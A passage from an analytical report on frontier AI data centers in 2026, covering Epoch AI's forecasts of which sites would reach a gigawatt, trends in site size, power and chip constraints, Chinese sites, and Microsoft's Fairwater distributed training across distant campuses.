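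On 3 November the department and the developers jointly asked to cancel a public hearing set to begin on 7 December, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality* (2026). The power plant's developer also waived its right to a decision by 23 November to avoid risking a refusal, according to Ashraf's *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*. The next state government will therefore probably decide on the permit. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to order a pause in the development of large data centers on her first day in office. It is unclear how the order would affect a campus already under construction. Work on the data center buildings continued because they do not need the air permit, but in early November they had no power.

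Delays like this one prolong the concentration at Abilene, which holds all the Stargate computing in the United States until another site opens. The next large campus Oracle plans to open is the one 20 km away.

The Wisconsin site may also be late, because it relies on the grid and the transmission company cannot start building the connection until the state's utility regulator approves it. The regulator accepted the application as complete but then withdrew that finding, so the company had to file again in September 2026, restarting the process. These details come from *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети*, an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews that relays research by the firm Aterio. Oracle had planned to open the campus in the second half of 2027. Aterio considers December 2027 realistic for the first power and October 2028 for full power. If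 the regulator is slow, full power could arrive as late as April 2029, after Epoch AI expected the whole campus to be finished.

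## Five sites forecast to reach one gigawatt in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published on 4 November 2025, forecast that five American sites would pass one gigawatt in 2026: Amazon's New Carlisle campus in January, Colossus 2 in February, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site (in Fayetteville, Georgia) in March, Meta's Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. It called the Microsoft site a borderline case. The public database it announced covered 13 sites at the time.

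The forecast was for one gigawatt of facility power, which Epoch AI put at about 1.3 times IT power, so a site needed roughly 770 MW of IT power to qualify. Epoch AI's rankings now use IT power. By the end of November 2026 only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had 1,000 MW of IT power, so checking the forecast against those rankings would give three failures instead of two.

The facility figures below are Epoch AI's current estimates of IT power multiplied by its default peak PUE, which is 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for SpaceXAI and Oracle.

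| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW | Facility power in that month (MW) | Facility power, end of November 2026 (MW) | 1 GW reached, on present estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 750 | 1,240 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 330 | 1,740 | June 2026 |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | 390 | 760 | Not reached, no growth projected |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 440 | 810 | Not reached, expected in 2027 |
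| Abilene | July 2026 | 580 | 1,150 | November 2026 |

None of the five sites reached a gigawatt in its forecast month. New Carlisle was about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were about four months late. Prometheus should reach a gigawatt in July 2027, fourteen months late, or in January 2027 if its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 1.4 instead of 1.2.

Epoch AI expects its estimated opening dates for record-holding sites to be within three months of the true date about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle may have been on time. But random errors would rarely make all five sites late. The forecast was probably biased toward early dates, because Epoch AI's analysis of build times defines each milestone as the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached a given size, and few building projects meet the earliest possible date at every stage. The outcomes are also Epoch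 AI's own estimates, so a flaw in its method could affect both the forecasts and the outcomes.

The forecast was much better at identifying which sites would be large. Its five sites were the five largest in Epoch AI's database a year later, when the database had grown to 99 sites. Epoch AI also expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and its estimate for the end of November was 1.475 million.

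### New Carlisle

Amazon owns the campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, and the Trainium2 chips in it, which Amazon designed and Anthropic uses. Outside air cools the chips directly, so the site lacks the large cooling plant that Epoch AI measures at other sites. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* mentions generators beside the buildings but no power plant, which suggests that the campus runs mainly on the grid.

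The campus's first seven buildings were in use by June 2025, with 398 MW of IT power. Four more followed in December. Another five brought IT power to 910 MW in March 2026 and facility power past a gigawatt. Epoch AI inferred the March date from how long earlier buildings had taken. In February those five buildings still lacked some of their generators, the only visible reason for the delay. Two more buildings brought IT power to 1,037 MW in October.

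Epoch AI counted seven buildings in use at Amazon's Indiana campus in October 2025. Amazon announced that the campus had cost $11 billion and was "fully operational" that month, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), which also reported that seven of 30 planned buildings were running within seven months. "Fully operational" must therefore have referred to the first half a million chips. Epoch AI now puts the cost of the site at $39.3 billion. Most of the difference is probably chips, since at Epoch AI's general rate the land, buildings and utility works for 1,037 MW would cost about $12 billion.

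New Carlisle belongs to Project Rainier, a group of Amazon sites in several states, including Pennsylvania, that Anthropic uses. Semafor reported that most of Rainier's chips answered users' questions. Anthropic trained models on some of them in the evening and paused training during the day, when more users were active. An outage on a weekday afternoon would therefore affect Anthropic's customers first, unless other sites had room for their requests, while an outage at night would delay a training run.

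At the end of 2025, New Carlisle held roughly two-fifths of Anthropic's computing capacity. Anthropic has since added a lot of capacity elsewhere. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected two other Amazon campuses to have about 680,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic by September, and Anthropic also rents all of Colossus 1, which has 276,000. New Carlisle has 818,000, or 46% of the total at those four sites. Its share of Anthropic's total capacity is smaller, because the four-site total leaves out Colossus 2 and capacity rented from other suppliers.

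Epoch AI doesn't expect New Carlisle to grow again until March 2028, when fourteen more buildings with Trainium3 chips would raise it to 1,925 MW and 1.75 million H100-equivalents. That date may be too early. Epoch AI got it by adding one year and ten months to May 2026, when it says foundations were visible, but its entry for 3 June describes the same land as bare.

### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

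SpaceXAI owns both Colossus sites, which are in Memphis, Tennessee. It built Colossus 1 inside a former Electrolux factory and had 100,000 H100 chips running there in September 2024, a little over four months after work began. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now puts the site at 340 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's computing capacity fell by about a quarter for about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025, while SpaceXAI was replacing cooling equipment and waiting for a third substation. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1.

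Colossus 2 is newer and more than three times as powerful. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes its chip counts from the S-1 filing of SpaceX, the parent company. An S-1 is the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. The filing lists 110,000 chips in a first cluster, 110,000 in a second and at least 220,000 in an expansion, all Nvidia B200s and B300s. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, those 440,000 chips equal 1.11 million H100s, Epoch AI's estimate for the site from June 2026. This estimate is firmer than most because the owner supplied the number of chips.

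Colossus 2 runs on natural gas turbines and batteries, so it could open without waiting for a large grid connection. SpaceXAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* put generation for Colossus 2 at about 1,300 MW and reported that only Colossus 1 drew power from the grid, at 300 MW. The June estimate of 946 MW of IT power implies about 1,320 MW for the whole site at a PUE of 1.4, which is close to Cleanview's generation figure.

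SpaceXAI projected that it would build Colossus 2 in 12 months, and Epoch AI's forecast followed that schedule. Crews began clearing land at the end of February 2025. A year later, only the first cluster was running, with 239 MW of IT power, and SpaceXAI was still installing cooling equipment and turbines. The site passed a gigawatt of facility power in June 2026, after fifteen and a half months. SpaceXAI had an existing building to start from, and although it missed its schedule, it was much faster than New Carlisle, which took just over two years from the first land clearing.

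By the end of November the site had 1,246 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI expected 1,531 MW in February 2027. Its three users are SpaceXAI itself, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Anthropic's capacity in Memphis depends on a landlord that sells a competing model, so a contract dispute, as well as an accident, could cut off its access. Anthropic's total capacity is more spread out than it was in 2025, but part of the new capacity is at two sites with the same owner in the same metropolitan area.

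### Prometheus

Meta owns and uses the chips at Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio. Epoch AI believes they are Nvidia B300s. The site combines ordinary data centers, space in buildings owned by the developers QTS and Vantage, and long weatherproof tents that Meta put up to save time. It runs the length of a business park.

Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes two gas plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, each of which supplies a set of six tents. In May 2026, the month of the forecast, the southern tents looked structurally complete, but the plant next to them was still under construction. On 31 August, a drone with an infrared camera showed hot roof vents on four of the six southern tents and turbines running at about 69% of the plant's rated 200 MW. The two observations agree closely, since four of six tents is 67%, and Epoch AI concluded that only those four were in use.

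Based on that evidence, Prometheus had 471 MW of IT power at the end of August. Its rank of fourth among the world's sites is based on a projection of 676 MW for 30 November, which Epoch AI made in early October from documents giving the plants' expected completion dates. If the northern plant was late, Prometheus was still behind Fayetteville.

Another set of six tents looked finished in August 2026. Their dedicated gas plant is not due until the third quarter of 2028, so they could stand without power for nearly two years. Epoch AI calls its date for these tents conservative, but Prometheus is still the clearest example among the five sites of buildings finished before their power supply.

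### Fayetteville and Abilene

Microsoft's Fayetteville site opened in October 2025 as the first working data center on a 615-acre campus that QTS is developing, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). Microsoft owns the chips and probably shares them with OpenAI. The second pair of buildings opened in June 2026, three months after the forecast date, and brought the site to 636 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. The site would reach a gigawatt of facility power only if its PUE (the ratio of facility power to IT power) were nearly 1.6, well above Epoch AI's usual range.

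Fayetteville missed the one-gigawatt mark mainly because it is smaller than Epoch AI thought in 2025. It could still pass the mark later, because QTS has started two more buildings on the campus for a tenant that Epoch AI could not identify. If the tenant is Microsoft and the new buildings match the earlier ones, the site would have about 950 MW of IT power and over 1,100 MW in total. If the tenant is another company, Epoch AI might count the new buildings as a separate data center, though the same storm could hit both.

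Construction delays account for Abilene's four months. At 103 MW of IT power per building and a PUE of 1.4, six buildings need about 865 MW and seven need about 1,009 MW, so Abilene passed a gigawatt only when the seventh opened. Epoch AI dates the opening to 1 November, which is probably a few weeks too early.

### Doubling in seven months or in ten

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when Colossus 1 launched, and that the record for IT power has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024.

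To fit the computing trend, Epoch AI's researchers found the largest site at each date and kept one data point for each time the record rose. They then plotted the logarithm of capacity against time, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and drew the line that fitted the past records best. Its slope is growth of 3.3 times a year:

doubling time = 12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 7 months

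The fit used only about ten records, each with an uncertain size and date. The researchers therefore ran 1,000 simulations, each time shifting the data at random within the expected errors and refitting the line. Most simulations gave growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, which means a doubling time of five to ten months.

Epoch AI has since corrected some of the records. Its June analysis had Prometheus in the lead in February and again in May 2026, at 490,000 and 760,000 H100-equivalents. It now estimates 419,000 for both dates, which would not have been a record. The trend still holds. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and Colossus 2 had 1,475,000 at the end of November 2026, almost fifteen times as many in 27 months, or one doubling every 6.9 months.

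The two rates differ mainly because newer chips do more computing per watt. Computing that doubles every seven months grows 3.3 times a year, and power that doubles every ten months grows 2.3 times, so computing per watt must grow by about 43% a year. The gain between the Colossus sites was smaller, at 25% a year. Colossus 1 began with about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and Colossus 2 has about 1,180. The 43% figure is rough because Epoch AI estimated the two trends separately, and different sites can hold the two records, as New Carlisle and Colossus 2 did in early November. Part of the gap between the seven-month and ten-month doubling times may also be noise.

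The difference between the rates affects exposure to attack and outage, because a new site can hold a much larger share of a company's computing than an older site with the same power.

### The largest sites planned for 2028

Epoch AI also projects how large the biggest known sites will become, which makes it possible to test the power trend. The record in early November 2026 was New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of IT power. If it doubles every ten months, then after *t* months:

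record = 1,037 MW × 2^(t/10)

The trend would reach 2,263 MW after about 11 months, in October 2027. That is the planned size of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest in Epoch AI's database, but Epoch AI expects the site to be completed in May 2028. The last column of the table gives the trend's value on each site's projected date.

| Site | Projected date | Projected IT power (MW) | Record on the ten-month trend (MW) |
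|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2027 | 1,531 | 1,340 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | January 2028 | 1,632 | 2,700 |
| New Carlisle | March 2028 | 1,925 | 3,220 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 | 2,263 | 3,660 |

Colossus 2 would keep the record ahead of the trend until early 2027, after which the known sites would fall far behind the trend. The gap is wider if the trend starts from the later estimate of 1,246 MW for Colossus 2, because it would then reach 2,263 MW in under nine months. A fifth large site, the Stargate campus in New Mexico, is due to reach 1,750 MW in 2028, but its power plant still lacks an air permit.

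Much of the gap at Fairwater Wisconsin comes from delay. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the site to be fully operational by September 2027, about a month before the trend would reach the site's size. The expected date is now about eight months later. The planned size has probably changed little, because the "upwards of $100B" that Epoch AI forecast in November would have paid for about 2.3 GW of IT power at the $44 billion per gigawatt it then assumed.

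The list of planned sites is also incomplete. Epoch AI includes a future site only when construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being finished. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to a gigawatt in less than 16 months, so construction may not have started yet on a site that will be larger than Fairwater Wisconsin in May 2028. For example, the 10 GW campus that OpenAI has leased from SB Energy isn't among Epoch AI's largest planned sites. New projects like this could close part of the gap, but further delays, which are reasonable to expect after 2026, would widen it.

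The planned sites stay much closer to the trend in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 4.1 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, or about 2,500 per megawatt, twice the figure for Colossus 2. Doubling every seven months from the end of November 2026 would give about 5.3 million by January 2028, so Hyperion would be only two or three months behind the trend. Epoch AI's June analysis forecast a pause in record growth after Colossus 2 and a return to the trend in late 2027 or early 2028.

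That return partly depends on a QTS site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which Epoch AI expected in June to have 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026 and 3.5 million a year later. With 990,000, the site would have ranked third in the world at the end of November, but it was not in the top five. Hyperion's projected schedule has held up better. In November 2025, Epoch AI dated its first phase to January 2028, and the forecast is still early 2028.

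### What could slow the growth

Electricity is the limit with the strongest evidence behind it. At Prometheus, finished buildings waited months for their gas plants, and SpaceXAI built Colossus 2 around its own turbines. Semafor's *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds* (2026) says developers are moving toward places that can supply power. The report it describes, by Bloom Energy, expects total US data center load to grow from 80 GW in 2025 to about 150 GW in 2028, with more than 40 GW in Texas, while California and Iowa lose ground. Bloom sells fuel cells to data centers that cannot get enough power from the grid, so it has an interest in forecasting shortage. The shift toward Texas, at least, also shows up in Epoch AI's database, which has more sites there than in any other state.

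Power shortages can slow the growth of the largest site and still increase the number of large sites in one region, if companies respond by building in the same few places. Shortages could also encourage companies to split a cluster among smaller power connections, as Microsoft has begun to do by linking its Fairwater sites.

Money is a weaker explanation so far. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would need to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep up the pace. In August, after a case study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing. These findings are compatible because a profitable company can borrow for a long time. But at $38 billion per gigawatt, the 3,660 MW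 site that the trend implies for May 2028 would cost about $139 billion, compared with $86 billion for a 2,263 MW site. Few companies could pay for such a site alone, and lenders may ask for more protection when so much of their money is in one place.

Equipment shortages are harder to separate from power shortages, because supplying power requires equipment such as turbines, substations and generators. Late generators probably delayed New Carlisle by some weeks. In its April review of the Stargate program, Epoch AI warned that procuring equipment at this scale would be difficult, and listed financing and political opposition as the other obstacles. Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has its smallest American site, has banned future data centers.

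Local opposition does not seem to have delayed any of the five sites, all of which had broken ground by early 2025. It is likely to matter more for sites that need permits in 2026 and 2027, such as the New Mexico campus.

### Horinger and the gap with China

The largest Chinese sites that Epoch AI tracks are much smaller. Huawei's Horinger data center, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 (81,000 H100-equivalents against 1,112,000), according to Epoch AI's November 2026 report on the site. Using the later estimate for Colossus 2, the share is 5.5%.

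Horinger has also grown more slowly. Crews began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building, with 42 MW of IT power, was in use in June 2025. Two more buildings brought the total to 170 MW by August 2026, 34 months after clearing began. Epoch AI dated these openings partly from satellite images in which blurred, colored streaks showed that the cooling fans were turning. Because no chip count had been published, it also assumed that about 76% of the racks were full, a rate reported for the wider data center zone.

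Horinger has less computing capacity than Colossus 2 because its chips are weaker and the site is smaller. It uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, which provide less than half as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as the chips at Colossus 2. Even with Nvidia chips like those at Colossus 2, Horinger's 170 MW would support only about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 18% of the June estimate for Colossus 2.

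The supply of chips probably limits the size too. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, fast memory stacked beside the processor, and Huawei has trouble getting enough of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory should widen from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these ratios imply that Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2028 if it used only domestic memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

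Horinger's power should double to 351 MW by February 2028, while its computing capacity grows by only about three-quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That would be 3.4% of Hyperion's projected capacity. One report suggests that the campus could eventually have up to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

Alibaba's Zhangbei site is larger than Horinger, so the 7% understates how much AI capacity China has in one place. Epoch AI's June data put Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, or 12% of the June estimate for Colossus 2. Epoch AI has searched the United States more thoroughly than other countries and may have missed a large site abroad, but a Chinese site would need about 11 times Zhangbei's capacity to match Colossus 2 today.

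## Microsoft's Fairwater: one cluster spread over distant sites

Fairwater is Microsoft's name for a family of AI data centers that share one design. Two are running: the site in Fayetteville, near Atlanta, is among the five largest in the world, and Microsoft plans to make the one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, the largest. They are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft wants to train a single model on both at once, over fiber that it has reserved for the purpose. If that works at full scale, a training cluster's chips don't have to be in one place, and the main technical reason for putting hundreds of thousands of them on one campus becomes much weaker.

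### Two sites and the fiber between them

Microsoft spread the cluster over distant sites because land and power are easier to find in several places than in one, according to its article *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. In the same article, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of the company's Azure cloud business, says that training the newest models takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

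Microsoft packs the chips at each site as tightly as it can. *Infinite scale* (2025), by Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, gives power figures of about 140 kW per rack and 1,360 kW per row, which implies roughly ten racks per row. The building has two floors, so engineers can keep the cables short by placing racks above one another as well as side by side. Each rack holds up to 72 Nvidia chips, as at Abilene, and an Ethernet network connects all the racks on the site, with 800 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) between chips.

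The AI WAN (wide area network) connects the sites. Microsoft says it added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year, some of it new and some bought years ago and repurposed. Neither article gives the capacity of the link between Georgia and Wisconsin, but the mileage sets a rough upper limit. Telecom companies usually count fiber miles strand by strand, so 120,000 miles would make about 170 strands, or 85 pairs, over a 700-mile route. At 51 terabits per second (Tbit/s) per pair, a standard figure for modern equipment, those pairs would carry about 4,400 Tbit/s. The real capacity from the added fiber must be far lower, because Microsoft spread it across the whole country.

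In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Guthrie tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on a tour of the Georgia site that Fairwater 4, a building then under construction nearby, would share a network of one petabit per second (1,000 Tbit/s) with the first. He says the AI WAN would connect both to Wisconsin. Fairwater 4 is probably the part of the Fayetteville site that opened in June 2026.

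When Microsoft announced its "AI superfactory" in November 2025, only the Georgia site was working. Epoch AI's data show no AI chips in use in Wisconsin until April 2026, when the site reached about 450,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 180,000 Nvidia chips. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reports that in June Microsoft declared its first data center there finished. ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* reported at the time that it was connected to the Georgia site. Together the two sites have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

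Guthrie's article calls the speed of light a key bottleneck and describes a building with an extra floor to shorten the cables, yet it also announces a cluster whose halves are 1,100 km apart. Both designs can make sense because the chips exchange two very different kinds of data.

### What the chips send one another

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its answers. Engineers usually do this in steps, and each step goes as follows.

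1. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and receives its own portion of a large batch of text.
2. The group runs the text through its copy and computes an update, which is one number per parameter for how that parameter should change.
3. The groups send their updates to one another and average them.
4. Every group applies the same average, so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

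This is data parallelism. In its synchronous form, every group must wait for the average before continuing, so one slow group delays the rest. Russinovich describes the same problem at Fairwater, where one bottleneck can leave all the other chips idle.

Large models don't fit on a single chip, so engineers also have to split the model among a group of chips. Those chips exchange intermediate results at every layer, many times in each step. Suppose a step needs 400 exchanges, one after another. Light in fiber takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer, so each exchange over 1,100 km would take 5.5 milliseconds, and all 400 would take 2.2 seconds. Within a building, the 400 delays would total well under a millisecond.

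So engineers keep each copy of the model inside one site and send only the updates between sites. An update travels once per step, so a delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Patel that the company splits models and uses data parallelism within the campus, then uses the AI WAN to add Wisconsin's chips to the same job.

### One step in round numbers

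Take a model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on two equal sites 1,100 km apart. Suppose that each step takes 5 seconds of computing, that each number in an update has 16 bits, and that the link carries 100 Tbit/s in each direction. Each site sends its whole update to the other:

size of the update = 1 trillion × 16 bits = 16 terabits

time to send it = 16 ÷ 100 = 0.16 seconds

delay due to distance = 1,100 km × 5 microseconds = 0.0055 seconds

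share of time lost = 0.1655 ÷ (5 + 0.1655) ≈ 3.2%

The distance causes only about a thirtieth of the pause. Moving the sites 5,000 km apart would raise the loss to 3.6%. Link capacity matters far more, as the table shows for the same model and distance.

| Link capacity (Tbit/s) | Bits per number | Updates exchanged | Pause per exchange (seconds) | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | Every step | 0.17 | 3.2% |
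| 10 | 16 | Every step | 1.6 | 24% |
| 10 | 4 | Every step | 0.41 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 16 | Every 24 steps | 1.6 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 4 | Every 24 steps | 4.0 | 3.2% |

Compressing the update to 4 bits and sending it every 24 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 96, so a link with about a hundredth of the capacity gives the same loss. The table also shows the worst case, in which the chips sit idle while an update travels. In practice they can often keep computing.

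Ege Erdil, quoted as an Epoch AI researcher in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, is more skeptical. He points out that every connection along a route adds a fixed delay, that the speed of light adds more, and that bandwidth gets harder to supply as models grow. These points are correct, but how much they matter depends on how often the sites must exchange data. The article describes chips updating one another several times a second. A 0.17-second pause would ruin a run at that rate, but is tolerable if the exchanges happen every 5 seconds.

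### What fewer and smaller updates cost

The drawback of sending updates less often is that the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, because each site trains its copy on different text. Averaging them then produces a different model from the one that exchanging updates after every step would have produced.

DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"), a method from Google DeepMind, is designed to limit the damage. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps. It then subtracts its current parameters from those it had at the last exchange, and the sites average the differences:

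combined change = average over sites of (old parameters − new parameters)

A second optimizer treats this average like an ordinary update. It also keeps momentum from earlier rounds, which gives a much better model than simply averaging the copies. A later version divides the model into fragments and sends a different one at each step, so the traffic is steady instead of in bursts.

Both versions still make every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from whichever groups of chips have sent them, waits briefly for slower groups and sends back the combined result. If a group fails, the syncer gives it a weight of zero and the others continue. When the failed group returns, it copies the current state from a healthy one. In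 the paper's experiments, each of 24 fragments was sent once every 24 steps while the chips kept computing.

For the trillion-parameter example, that schedule would need a steady 133 Gbit/s, or 33 Gbit/s at 4 bits per number. A single color of light in one fiber can carry 800 Gbit/s, so the link would no longer be a serious constraint if the method works at that scale.

The evidence on quality is encouraging but comes from small models. Douillard and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. The conventional run averaged 70.1 on seven text benchmarks and 58.7 on seven image benchmarks. The run in eight decoupled groups, with heavy simulated hardware failures, averaged 69.8 and 58.6. After further training for practical use, the decoupled model scored three points lower on a knowledge test and five points higher on a mathematics test, which suggests the individual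 scores are noisy. Using sixteen groups instead of eight hurt a 2-billion-parameter model somewhat, mainly on images, where its average fell from 37.6 to 33.6 without any hardware failures.

Compression has a much sharper limit. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the same small model's error on held-out data by 0.09%. Going to 2 bits raised it by 32%, and going to 1 bit raised it by 83%. At 1 bit, the model also scored zero on images. On this evidence, the factor of four in the table barely affects the model's quality, but compressing further degrades it.

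The largest of these quality comparisons used a 9-billion-parameter model. The researchers argue, with some support, that the method improves with scale. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the decoupled method was slightly worse than the conventional one after 26 billion tokens and slightly better after 1.3 trillion. But a frontier model may be hundreds of times larger than anything they tried, so a developer would take a considerable risk by using the method for a run that occupies a billion-dollar cluster for months.

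### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt run

A developer who wants to avoid that risk can keep ordinary synchronous training and buy a higher-capacity link between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates what this would take for a training run far larger than any so far. Its hypothetical network joins 23 data centers in the eastern United States with a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Each data center is beside a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together the sites would draw 10 GW and hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips.

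The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. With a batch of 1.1 billion tokens per step, the run takes about 1.8 million steps of just under 5 seconds each. The estimate allows 5% of each step, or 250 milliseconds, for exchanging updates. An update at 16 bits per number is about 1,150 terabits, so a link of 6,000 Tbit/s sends it in 190 milliseconds, and the trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds. The total of 214 milliseconds is just under the limit, so the run takes at most five days longer than on one campus.

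A link of 6,000 Tbit/s would have thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but would cost far less than the data centers it connects. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million. Building the sites would cost around $90 billion, and the racks of chips another $150 billion. At the same rates, a link of that capacity between Microsoft's two Fairwater sites would cost about $75 million, or 0.3% of Epoch AI's modeled cost for Fayetteville alone.

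The weakest assumption is probably the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer steps and exchanges, but past a certain size the extra text adds almost nothing. The assumed batch of 1.1 billion tokens is extrapolated from published work on smaller runs, and DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, was trained with batches of at most 63 million. If the useful limit were 110 million, training would take ten times as many steps of about half a second each, and 5% of a step would be 24 milliseconds. The delay around the ring would take up all of that, however much capacity the owner bought. A shorter ring would help, and so would overlapping the exchange with computing, which the estimate conservatively leaves out.

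Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power. Distant sites have more points of failure and need more complicated software and permits from several states. A campus can also run any future training method, including one that needs constant communication and so would not work across the country. Epoch AI expects single sites up to about a gigawatt, and linked sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each once a cluster passes 10 GW. Microsoft already plans to link sites whose combined power is still well below 10 GW.

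### What anyone has actually done

Developers have already trained models that were leading at the time across more than one data center. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though neither company has published the distances. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four buildings near one another, which together drew perhaps 40 MW.

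Training over long distances has been done only in tests. In May 2025 Nvidia tried a similar strategy on a model with 340 billion parameters between two data centers 1,000 km apart, close to Fairwater's distance. Google's researchers used the decoupled method to train a 12-billion-parameter model in eight groups spread over four regions of the United States. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary for Google's blog, Douillard (2026) puts the connections at 2 to 5 Gbit/s, about what data centers can already get without new cables. He adds that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have been. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved the bandwidth that a conventional run needs. A fairer comparison is with the same method in one data center, which was about as fast. The trillion-parameter example would need at least seven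 times the bandwidth used in Google's test.

The results on failures are mostly simulated. The experiments used thousands of real chips, and the simulations covered up to 2.4 million, assuming that each chip fails once a year. At that rate, 300,000 chips, about the number at Fayetteville, would have a failure every 105 seconds. In the model, a tightly coupled cluster that can drop broken machines and continue does useful work 80% of the time, compared with 96% for the same chips in eight independent groups. These percentages are illustrative because the failure rate is an arbitrary choice. The gain doesn't depend on distance, so eight halls on one campus would benefit in the same way.

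The chips and fiber for training a model across Fairwater's two sites exist, and Nvidia has run tests over that distance. Neither of Microsoft's articles names a model trained across the sites, because both were published months before the Wisconsin site opened. As of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no long-distance training run at frontier scale, though Microsoft may have done one since without announcing it.

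### Google's many mid-sized sites

Google has spread its chips over more sites than Microsoft, but over shorter distances. It has three sites in and around Omaha, on both sides of the Nebraska–Iowa border, and a fourth about 80 km away in Lincoln, Nebraska. In June 2026 these four had about 510,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and the largest had 160,000. Google is also building a site in Cedar Rapids, in eastern Iowa. Epoch AI projects that the five sites will have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, as many as the two Fairwater sites have together now, with no more than about 320,000 at any one site. Google has a similar group of sites in central Ohio, in New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster, which had another 520,000 in mid-2026.

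The delay between Omaha and Lincoln is 0.4 milliseconds, so synchronous training across them should be easier than across Fairwater. Epoch AI's data show where the chips are but not which jobs they run, so Google may use each site separately. Either way, Google would lose at most a third of the chips in the Nebraska and Iowa group to a fire or equipment failure at one site, but a regional power failure or severe winter storm could stop several sites at once. Fairwater's halves are far enough apart that one storm is unlikely to reach both. Google's group is therefore better protected than Fairwater against small accidents but more exposed to regional ones, though Google also has sites in Oregon, Nevada, Arizona and Oklahoma.

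### Serving users is easier to divide

Groups of chips that answer users' questions don't need to exchange results, so a company can spread them over many states. The distance adds little delay, since even a 4,800 km trip takes only 24 milliseconds and users usually wait seconds for an answer to begin.

Surviving the loss of a site takes spare capacity, however. If a company serves users from *N* equal sites and one fails, the others can take over all of its work only if each site was running at no more than (*N* − 1) ÷ *N* of its capacity. With two sites the limit is 50%, which is very expensive. With four it is 75%, and with thirteen it is 92%. Using many mid-sized sites therefore makes it much cheaper to keep a chatbot running through an accident.

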